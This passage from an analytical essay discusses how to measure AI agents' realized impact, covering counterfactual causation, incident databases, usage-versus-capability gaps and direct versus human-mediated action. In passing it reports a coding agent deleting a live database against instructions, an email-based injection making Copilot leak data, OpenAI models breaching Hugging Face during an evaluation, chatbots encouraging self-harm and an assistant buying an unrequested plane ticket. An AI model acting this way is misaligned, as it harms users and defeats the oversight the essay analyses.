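If a fund places a $500,000 order when either of two agents favors it, and both do, removing one agent would not stop the purchase. Each agent therefore has a realized impact of zero, although together they caused the purchase. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If the fund buys only when both agents agree, removing either one would stop the purchase. Each agent then has a realized impact of $500,000, and adding their scores counts the $500,000 order as $1 million.

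These figures rest on the comparison lawyers call the but-for test, in which one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. David Lewis proposed the best-known philosophical theory of this kind in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he later revised it fairly radically because of doubts about preemption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced.

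The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl offered another solution in 2001. They describe a situation with variables and equations. Let A = 1 if agent A sends its order, B = 1 if agent B does, and O = 1 if the fund buys. Then

O = max(A, B)

Halpern and Pearl's original definition allows the but-for test to be applied under conditions that did not occur, with some restrictions. If we set B to 0, the purchase depends on A, so A's order is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Since B was actually 1, A's order alone is no longer a cause. The two orders together are the cause, and each is part of it. The versions differ on what counts as a cause, but both include the two agents in the explanation, whereas the simple but-for test leaves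 them both out.

Now suppose A's order arrives a second earlier, and the software rejects B's as a duplicate. Removing A's order would still change nothing, because B's would have gone through. Halpern discusses the same structure with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had not. The solution is to add variables for whose rock hits. For the trade, the added variable is whether the software carried out B's order, and we hold it at its actual value, "no". If we then remove A's order, the fund buys nothing, so A's order caused the purchase and B's did not. An assessor therefore needs the log of executed orders as well as the list of orders sent.

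These definitions determine whether something was a cause, but a score also requires an amount. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the example of the simultaneous orders, one change is enough, so each agent's degree is 1/2.

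The degree of responsibility measures how close a cause came to being decisive. It cannot divide an effect into shares, so it does not justify crediting each agent with half of the $500,000. Degrees of responsibility do not generally add up to 1. The 11 voters' degrees add up to almost 2, while Suzy's 1/2 and Billy's 0 add up to 1/2.

It is safer to attribute $500,000 to the pair as a whole and describe each agent's part in words. The scoring method is likely to matter more for AI agents than for human traders, because copies of one model that receive the same data will often make the same decision. Removing one copy at a time could then make a very influential model look harmless.

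Investigators also need to look for every cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) notes that earlier methods mostly searched for a single smallest set of causes, although determining legal responsibility can require finding them all. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, such a search could stop after finding agent A and miss B.

### One action, one copy or every copy

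The unit of account is what gets scored, which can be one action, one running copy of a system, or all its copies together. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, a vase is on a moving belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off, then puts it back, and it breaks. If each action is scored separately, the agent saved the vase and then destroyed it, but its behavior as a whole had no effect on the vase, which would have broken anyway.

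The choice matters most for systems with many users. Suppose a conversation with a shopping assistant raises the user's spending by one cent on average, an effect few people would call efficacy. If the assistant has 500 million conversations a day, all copies together raise spending by $5 million a day.

The unit can even determine whether a system's impact is rising or falling. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often people in the United States sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

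| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with such a response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

The share fell by almost half, while the total rose by about two-thirds. Someone scoring individual conversations will conclude that chatbots became safer, while someone scoring all chatbots together will conclude that they did more damage.

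The estimates are rough. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this figure to every company's chatbots. Their model gives a probability of only 59% that use rose while harm per conversation fell. The estimates also count chatbots' responses, not the effects of those responses on users. Measuring the chatbots' realized impact would require knowing what happened to these people afterward, and what would have happened if they had talked to a friend, called a helpline or told nobody.

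A total also doesn't show who bears the effect. The shopping assistant's $5 million could be one cent from each of 500 million conversations or $10,000 from each of 500 people. Beckers and colleagues point out that adding up harms treats a policy that is certain to harm one chosen person the same as a policy that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm, because the expected harm is equal. Yet most people find it worse to single out a victim.

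### Delayed and diffuse effects

A measurement of impact misses any effects that occur after the period it covers. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will later break. If an assessor compares the next moment with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the vase is intact in both cases, so the action seems to have had no effect. Repeating the comparison after each later action does not help, because the vase is then already on the belt whether or not the agent acts, so its breaking never counts against the agent. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by projecting what would follow from acting and from doing nothing, and comparing those futures.

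That is possible in a small simulated world, but much harder in a company. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical agent whose goal is to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most to the company in the long run. The agent reads applications, interviews candidates, makes the final decision and then analyzes how the new employees perform. A bias in its choices could become entrenched before anyone noticed, and the most severe consequences might be visible only by comparing many companies that used such agents.

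The hiring agent's effects would be diffuse as well as delayed. Chan and colleagues call an impact diffuse when it is hard to observe and shows up mainly in aggregate, across many cases. The shopping assistant's extra cent is an example. If spending per conversation has a standard deviation of $20, an experiment would need about 63 million conversations in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Almost nobody could run this experiment except the company that operates the assistant, which could do it in a day.

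Even that company would find the effect only if it looked for it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) warns that AI providers and deployers may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, which then come to light only if the people affected report them. People who have each spent only one extra cent will not report it.

The baseline becomes more speculative as time passes, so a longer period is not always better. An assessor can reasonably assume that the clerk would still have been paying the invoices after a month, but after ten years the firm might have changed its suppliers, merged with a rival or bought a different agent. The assessor can at least report the effect at several dates.

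### The case for counting only effects

Realized impact is appealing mainly because it rests on evidence. An agent's score can't be raised by what it might do with better tools or another year of engineering. Anyone who promises huge savings or predicts disaster has to point to something that has changed.

The baseline is still a supposition, but an experiment can often test it. The firm could randomly assign half of its invoices to the agent and the other half to a clerk. The clerk's results would then be a good estimate of what would have happened to the agent's half without the agent. A claim about what a determined criminal could do with an agent is much harder to test safely.

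Realized impact also suits decisions about the past, such as who should pay for a loss or whether last year's subscription was worth the money.

### What incident records can establish

Outside experiments, much of the public evidence about what agents have caused comes from incident databases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. It separates realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. Of the two, the registry counts only the deletion as realized harm.

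Of the registry's 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realized harm. These include 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, but only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the overall percentage would fall even if no agent became safer. The 38% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents do harm, or of the share of their failures that do harm.

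Comparisons between kinds of agent have the same weakness. Among the generative systems that acted by themselves, 54% of records for fully autonomous systems involve realized harm, compared with 8% for those that need a person's approval. These percentages mostly reflect which events people reported, since the approval group contains only two records of real attacks or spontaneous failures, compared with 33 in the fully autonomous group. They therefore don't show that approval prevents most harm. Kumar and colleagues have no count of how many agents of either kind ran without incident, and no matched systems as a baseline. They explicitly decline to estimate failure rates or causal effects.

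A well-sourced record can establish that a kind of effect has occurred at least once, and often how it came about. A set of records also gives a minimum for the total, but that minimum can be far below the actual number. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their chatbot study, they found two matching cases for 2024, compared with their estimate of 2.4 million. For 2025, they found 12 matching entries, but the count of harmful conversations rose to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarized large numbers of conversations, one of which was drawn from a statement by OpenAI.

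Databases also differ in what they count. Kumar and colleagues record each campaign once, however many victims it has. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. They also find that legal definitions differ on whether harm must have occurred. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California's SB 53 also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even when nobody has been hurt.

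Better records would help identify what caused an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what news outlets have published or people have volunteered, while developers can collect much fuller data about their own systems. But even a perfect log would show only what happened. Estimating impact would still require a baseline, and estimating an incident rate would require a count of the runs without incidents.

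### Unused systems, luck and late scores

One objection to this definition is that an unused system scores zero, whatever it could do. That score is accurate, since the system has not done anything yet, but it should not be treated as a forecast. Publishing the number of hours or tasks behind each score would help readers distinguish a system that caused no harm in a million tasks, which is informative, from one that has never been used.

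Luck is a more serious problem. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each has a degree of *blame* of 1/10, the responsibility each could expect to bear given what they knew before firing. Suppose ten copies of the invoice agent each pay a $50,000 invoice without checking it, and one invoice turns out to be forged. The copy that paid it has caused a $50,000 loss and the other nine have caused none, although all ten behaved identically.

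Scoring all the copies together removes this unfairness, because the model gets one score for all ten payments. Luck still affects that score, since another year might have brought three forgeries or none. Chockler and Halpern account for luck by averaging over what might have happened, weighted by probability. An assessor who does the same is estimating expected impact and can no longer claim to count only actual effects.

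Finally, realized impact can be scored only after the harm has happened, sometimes long after, so the score comes too late to prevent that harm. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a security breach. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified its own unreleased models as the cause only the following week. Moon's *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other* (2026) reports that by July 29 OpenAI had found that other services were affected too, so any earlier score of the agents' realized impact would have been too low.

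## How much of the capacity is exercised

The invoice agent from the earlier examples can pay out $50,000 a day. On a Monday with $30,000 in genuine invoices, it uses 60% of that capacity. This calculation is seldom possible for real systems because capacity and effect are rarely measured in the same unit. Benchmark scores indicate which tasks a model can complete, company logs record what customers asked it to do, and measuring what difference it made usually requires an experiment. Several studies published in 2026 still compare two of these. Most found a gap, though the way researchers measured it sometimes accounts for part of it.

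### What people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a program or sending an email. A Claude model classified each call from its context. Based on these classifications, an estimated 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only an estimated 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

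The totals are less reassuring than those percentages, since 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions, and about 270,000 calls showed no sign of human involvement. Anthropic also treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified a person in the loop when there was none. But the figures could also overstate the agents' unsupervised impact, because customers may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it, and some actions may never have affected the outside world. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades in the sample went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

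Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and time each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic compares this estimate with a turn length of about 42 minutes.

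The 42 minutes and the five hours measure different things, as Anthropic explains, so dividing one by the other does not show that people use 14% of what the model can do. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, which measures how hard the task is, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude actually ran. If Claude worked ten times as fast as a person (an invented ratio), it would finish a five-hour task in half an hour, and the longest turns would already exceed METR's estimate. METR also tests models without interruptions or real consequences, whereas Claude Code stops to ask questions and its users interrupt it.

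Anthropic still concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its better evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly. If the model's ability had been the only limit, their length should have jumped with each new release. Anthropic suggests that turns lengthened because experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, and because the product improved. Product improvements complicate the argument because they add to what the model and its tools can do together, so some of the growth may be new capacity.

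Anthropic also reports that between August and December, its staff's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These changes are consistent with an overhang, but equally consistent with improvements in the models.

The approval figures are easier to interpret. Claude Code asks by default for permission before each action, and users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them use full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from being in the loop to being on it, which raises the agent's efficacy in Dung's sense without any change to the model. (People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so the figures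 need not mean that individuals change this much.)

How much people delegate also depends on the product. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares blog posts and articles produced in Claude's chat and office-work products with those produced in Claude Code. The median conversation in the chat and office-work products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude Code users more often choose the most capable models, but a gap in autonomy remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model.

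### The tasks AI could do and the tasks people give it

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure called "observed exposure", which compares the share of a job's tasks that people already do with Claude with the share that a language model could theoretically speed up. The tasks come from O*NET, a US database covering around 800 occupations. For the theoretical share, Anthropic uses ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise.

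A theoretically feasible task counts toward the observed score only if Claude's traffic contains enough work-related use for that task. It gets full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if Claude assists a person. Anthropic averages each set of scores, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it. The calculation would look like this for an invented job in an accounts department.

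| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Use of Claude | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices to orders | 40% | 1 | Automated | 1 |
| Answering suppliers' emails | 30% | 1 | Assists a person | 0.5 |
| Updating the payment system | 20% | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| Opening the mail | 10% | 0 | None | 0 |
| **Whole job** | | **80%** | | **55%** |

The two totals are not quite on the same scale. If the clerk used Claude's help for all three feasible tasks but automated none of them, observed exposure would be 45%, compared with a theoretical score of 80%. If the firm automated all three, observed exposure would be 90%, above the theoretical score. So a gap between the two numbers doesn't measure only unused capacity. The half weight also bears on the dispute over direct and mediated impact, because it counts what Claude does through a person half as much as what it automates.

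For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers reach 67%. Thirty percent of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, have zero observed exposure because their tasks hardly appear in Claude's traffic.

The measured usage and the theoretical ratings are both probably too low. Anthropic sees only its own traffic, so it misses whatever programmers do with other companies' models. The ratings reflect the language models of early 2023, which could do far less than those of 2026. Nobody can tell from these data which error is larger.

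People don't use AI for some tasks it could do, for reasons that have little to do with the model. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills and giving pharmacies prescription information as fully feasible, and Anthropic agrees with the rating but has never observed Claude doing it. The general obstacles Anthropic lists include legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a person to verify the result.

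Even a task that people do with Claude every day may have had no effect on employment, the outcome of interest here. Anthropic compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% with none, and found no clear difference in how their unemployment rates had changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The comparison would have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in the exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic notes that some of these young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or gone back to school.

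### Novices in a laboratory

A randomized trial comes closest to measuring realized impact against a proper baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Neither group received instructions for the experiments.

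Leading models seemed to have considerable capacity, having outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. Before the trial, a panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three central tasks.

Five of the 76 people without AI did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with it (5.2%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

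Only nine people finished, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of no effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. There were also signs that AI helped in ways the completion rate doesn't measure. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The results make a very large effect unlikely for these people and models, but a moderate one is still possible.

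The gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results has at least two sources, and only one of them is unused capacity. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, so the benchmarks had overstated what the models could do for a novice on that task. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, which suggests that they left some of the models' abilities unused. More use might not have helped, though, since participants who used AI more heavily were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

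The result is very different for computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. The models often did better still when working alone, so in those cases the novices used only part of the models' capacity.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their trial as a worst-case estimate. The trial used models from mid-2025, and they expect both the models and people's skill with them to improve. They also tested novices, mostly undergraduates, and more practiced users might have got more out of the same models.

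### The chain from capability to impact

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect gaps like these. In a guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a long causal chain separates an increase in AI's capability from any impact on society. The chain has four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt to them. Narayanan's slide presentation, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage, in order: language models, an AI code editor, individuals who create simple apps with AI, and extreme personalization.

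The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Each stage between the two has its own limits on speed.
3. Many of those limits, such as regulation, habits and the way organizations work, lie outside the AI system.
4. A better model therefore cannot remove them by being better.
5. So impacts will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly.

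Narayanan and Kapoor argue that making a capability available is different from people using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. They also cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

The fourth step is the weak one. A more capable model can be easier to use, need less extra software and make fewer mistakes that somebody has to check, all of which shorten the chain. GPT-5, whose launch Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, is an example. It chose automatically when to "think", and use of thinking models rose dramatically. They fairly count this as progress in products, but it shows that a developer can sometimes remove a barrier in a single release. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes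 able to improve itself.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals are slow to buy AI tools, but individual doctors can use a chatbot without asking permission. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys reached different doctors and asked different questions. Consulting a chatbot once about a drug interaction might count in one survey but not the other, and neither figure shows how often the answer changed a patient's treatment.

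They also disagree about whether time spent is a good measure. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which Narayanan and Kapoor take as a sign of shallow adoption. AI Futures Project answers that a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Some news outlets suspected that this had happened in the United States, which the government denied. AI Futures Project is right on this point, because hours of use can stand in for impact only where each hour matters about equally, and a decision about tariffs matters more than a great many emails.

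AI Futures Project also expects most of the impact to come from a few adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own models, so they skip most of the steps between a model's capability and its impact. If they account for most of the impact, the slow average rate of adoption across the economy is a poor guide to AI's eventual impact.

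Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument about slow diffusion to the labor market but make an exception for misuse. In their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. For misuse, they rely instead on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on preparations that would make society more resilient.

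### Is the gap closing?

Adoption is growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people used generative AI at work or at home in May 2026. Only a quarter of these users, or about 15% of the people surveyed, used it every day.

Some evidence suggests that people get more out of AI with practice. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that more experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. In the June report, Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do by itself. Their estimates were higher than the observed exposure for their occupations but lower than the theoretical score. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents were regular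 Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, so their estimates are probably higher than other people's would be.

None of this shows that the gap is closing, because the gap depends on capacity as well as use. If people hand over twice as many tasks in a year when the number of tasks AI can do also doubles, they use the same share of its capacity as before. Anthropic's theoretical scores are fixed at their 2023 level, so they don't include later growth in capacity. Measured against them, any growth in use will make the gap appear to narrow, even in a year when capacity grows faster than use.

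*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that impacts may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. This limited objection is sound, because gradual early impact would be expected whether the barriers were permanent or about to give way.

### Does a ranking by capacity predict a ranking by effect?

If people exercised the same share of every system's capacity, the most capable systems would also have the largest effects, and it would hardly matter which definition of efficacy an assessor chose. The size of the gap would not matter, only whether it was even. Suppose effect equals capacity multiplied by the share of it that people exercise. System A then has a larger effect than system B only if

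capacity of A ÷ capacity of B > share exercised of B ÷ share exercised of A

On Anthropic's figures, computer and mathematical occupations exercise about 35% of their theoretical exposure (33 ÷ 94). A group with half that theoretical exposure (47%) would have higher actual use if it exercised just over 70% of it. This is only an illustration, given the problems of scale in those figures, but differences in uptake of that size are common. Tasks with the top theoretical rating include both ones that people automate every day and drug refills, which Claude has never handled.

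A system that cannot do a task will usually have little effect on it, as only 3% of Claude's observed use falls on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as infeasible. A high feasibility rating is much less informative. When Anthropic compared its measures with the US government's projections of job growth up to 2034, each additional 10 percentage points of *observed* exposure went with projected growth 0.6 points lower. The theoretical ratings alone had no such relationship with projected growth. The relationship is slight, and projections are not evidence of actual effects, but the measure that includes use matched the projections better than the one based on capacity.

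The share of capacity that is exercised also varies among types of misuse. Attackers can skip the committees and training sessions that slow down a hospital, so capacity may predict effect better for attacks than for office work. But skipping those steps doesn't give attackers laboratory skills. An agent can break into a website without anyone doing physical work, whereas the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had to keep cells alive for weeks. A single ranking of "dangerous capabilities" that included both a hacking agent and a biology chatbot would hide this difference.

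A ranking by capacity is therefore most reliable among systems that people use in the same way. If two coding agents run in the same product, for similar users and with the same approval settings, the more capable one will probably accomplish more. But people use a coding agent and a pharmacy assistant differently, so the less capable of the two could easily accomplish more, and an assessor would need evidence of uptake to know which does.

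## Direct impact: acting with no person in between

Uptake matters only when a person has to act on an agent's output. An agent that can place trades without approval doesn't need to persuade an investor first. Its impact is direct because no human decision or act comes between its output and the effect. Earlier human acts, such as building the agent, switching it on and giving it a password, don't make its impact mediated, because by that standard no machine would ever have had a direct impact.

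### Dung's three grades

Dung's scale, which follows the person's place in the control loop, has three grades.

- **None:** a human is fully in the loop, and the system only presents information.
- **Low:** a human is on the loop, while the system controls a physical or virtual environment.
- **High:** the system acts successfully on the physical world to achieve its goals, and nobody assists or monitors it.

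A language model without tools has no efficacy on this scale because it produces only text. The AI that controls an opponent in a video game has low efficacy. It acts on its environment by itself, but that environment is only virtual. Although both systems change what appears on a screen, the game AI also changes the state of the game. A language model without tools can only advise someone to open a door, but when the game opponent opens one, the game continues with that door open, whether or not anyone is watching.

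The grades mix whether a person is involved with whether the environment is physical. Waymo's driverless cars navigate real streets, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the company monitors them remotely. Dung's top grade excludes monitoring, so a strict reading puts these cars on the same level as the video-game opponent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix places the two kinds of system far apart, with the car at E.4 and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at E.1.

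### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but cannot move, except to communicate with their eyes. Dung accepts that they lack efficacy, though they score high on the other four dimensions of agency. People with paraplegia do have efficacy, since they can affect their surroundings directly in many ways. Dung also holds that even bacteria affect the world without human intervention. Bacteria therefore rank higher on this dimension than people with locked-in syndrome, even though these people can act through others, for example by instructing a lawyer to sell a company.

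This example doesn't refute the dimension, which measures only what a being can do without support. The person can't sell the company unless someone is there to read the eye movements. The score shouldn't be treated as a measure of influence, which in this case could be enormous.

With a computer that tracks eye movements, however, the same person could send an email or pay a bill without anyone's help. So whether a person can act directly depends on their equipment, just as a language model's ability to act directly depends on its tools.

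### Four things a person can do

In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. A person could take part in such a purchase in four ways.

| The person's role | How the purchase works | If the person does nothing | Impact |
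|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | The assistant lists shops and flights, and the user picks one and pays | No purchase | Mediated |
| Approving | The assistant fills in the order and asks the user to confirm it | No purchase | Mediated |
| Carrying out | The assistant chooses the ticket, and the user buys it as instructed | No purchase | Mediated |
| Supervising | The assistant buys the ticket and notifies the user, who can cancel it | The purchase goes through | Direct |

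A simple test of whether an agent's effect is direct is whether it would still happen if the person did nothing. Suppose two firms each give an employee ten minutes to review each payment an agent submits. At the first firm, the payment lapses unless the employee clicks "yes". At the second, it goes through unless the employee clicks "no". Both firms might advertise human oversight, but the agent's effect is direct only at the second, where the employee supervises payments without having to approve them.

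A supervisor who watches a purchase and lets it through has also made a decision, and may deserve some of the blame, but the purchase did not need that decision. Supervision can prevent or reverse a direct effect if the supervisor notices in time, which the user in the cheesecake example did not. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend that actions people can review only afterward be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

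Deciding and supervising fit easily into Dung's grades, but approving falls between "none" and "low". The assistant does more than present information, since it makes the purchase once the user agrees, yet it cannot act alone. Carrying out an instruction gets the same "none" as deciding, although the system then makes the choice and the user supplies only the labor.

### Approval by habit

Suppose an employee approves 400 payments a day for the invoice agent, spends two seconds on each, and has not refused one in a year. Formally, a person decides on every payment. Shavit and colleagues describe approval as a standard way to limit an agent's worst failures, but point out that people need enough context to understand what they are approving and can't consider each request properly when there are many. They worry that approval will become a "rubber stamp" and suggest minimum review times as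 one remedy. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent indicate that some users stop approving individual actions altogether.

If an employee refuses no payments in a year, the employee may be approving them without checking, or the agent may have proposed nothing wrong. The firm could find out which by planting 20 payments that the employee ought to refuse. If the employee stops 19, the approval is a real safeguard. If the employee stops none, the approval only adds two seconds to each payment, and the firm should choose its other safeguards as if the agent paid directly. Stopping 12 would mean that roughly 40% of bad payments of this kind get through.

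The impact is still mediated in all three cases, since nothing happens until the employee clicks. But "human in the loop" describes only how the software is configured. The label is of little use without data on how often employees refuse, which can differ greatly between two firms with identical software.

### The agent that hires people

An agent can also pay a person to carry out its decisions. The website RentAHuman, which lists more than 787,000 profiles, advertises that "AI agents can now hire people in the real world", for example to inspect a storefront or collect a package. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported in February 2026 that an agent helping to run a convention noticed beer was running low and paid a person to deliver some.

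There is little evidence of how often this happens. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman, as they stood on May 31. Of these, 676 labeled the requester as human and only 72 as an agent or bot. Three-quarters of the 72 asked for something in the physical world, compared with 45% of the human-labeled listings. But the 72 came from only 20 displayed names, and the labels, which users or the platform supply, don't prove that an AI acted independently. A listing also doesn't prove that anyone did the job, and more than half of the 779 were already marked as canceled.

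The agents on the site usually work for a company or a developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reproduces a listing that asks for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at a door in Barcelona, an errand that may well have been David's idea. It is therefore better established that an agent could, without instructions, come up with an errand, hire someone and pay them than that this is common.

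If the beer delivery happened as reported, it had both direct and mediated effects. The payment was direct, assuming the agent could spend money without approval, but the beer's arrival was mediated because a person had to carry it. Directness is therefore a property of individual effects, and calling a whole system "direct" is shorthand. If the agent had sent a delivery robot instead, the beer's arrival would also have been direct, even though the agent's choice and the result would have been the same.

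Krook argues that an AI agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects, and calls this an "indirect (disembodied)" capability. He also describes a principle of criminal law that suggests treating some hired people as tools. In an old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know about the poison and passed the apple to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. The law regards his wife as an "innocent agent", a kind of puppet, and Saunders as the perpetrator.

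The comparison has limits, because the person who delivered the beer knew what they were carrying and could have refused. (Whether such a free choice breaks the causal chain is a separate dispute.) The principle also exists to assign guilt, and an AI system cannot be found guilty of anything under current law. But the comparison does reveal a distinction that Dung's grades leave out. A search engine and an agent that directs fifty paid couriers both need people for every physical effect, so neither has any efficacy over physical things. Yet the agent chooses what the couriers do, while the search engine's users choose for themselves. An assessor can capture this difference by recording who chose an action separately from who carried it out.

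### Direct action that moves nothing

An AI agent can send money, delete data or deploy code without a person in between and without moving any object. Directness is therefore separate from physicality, and both direct and mediated impacts can be physical or non-physical.

| | An object moves | No object moves |
|---|---|---|
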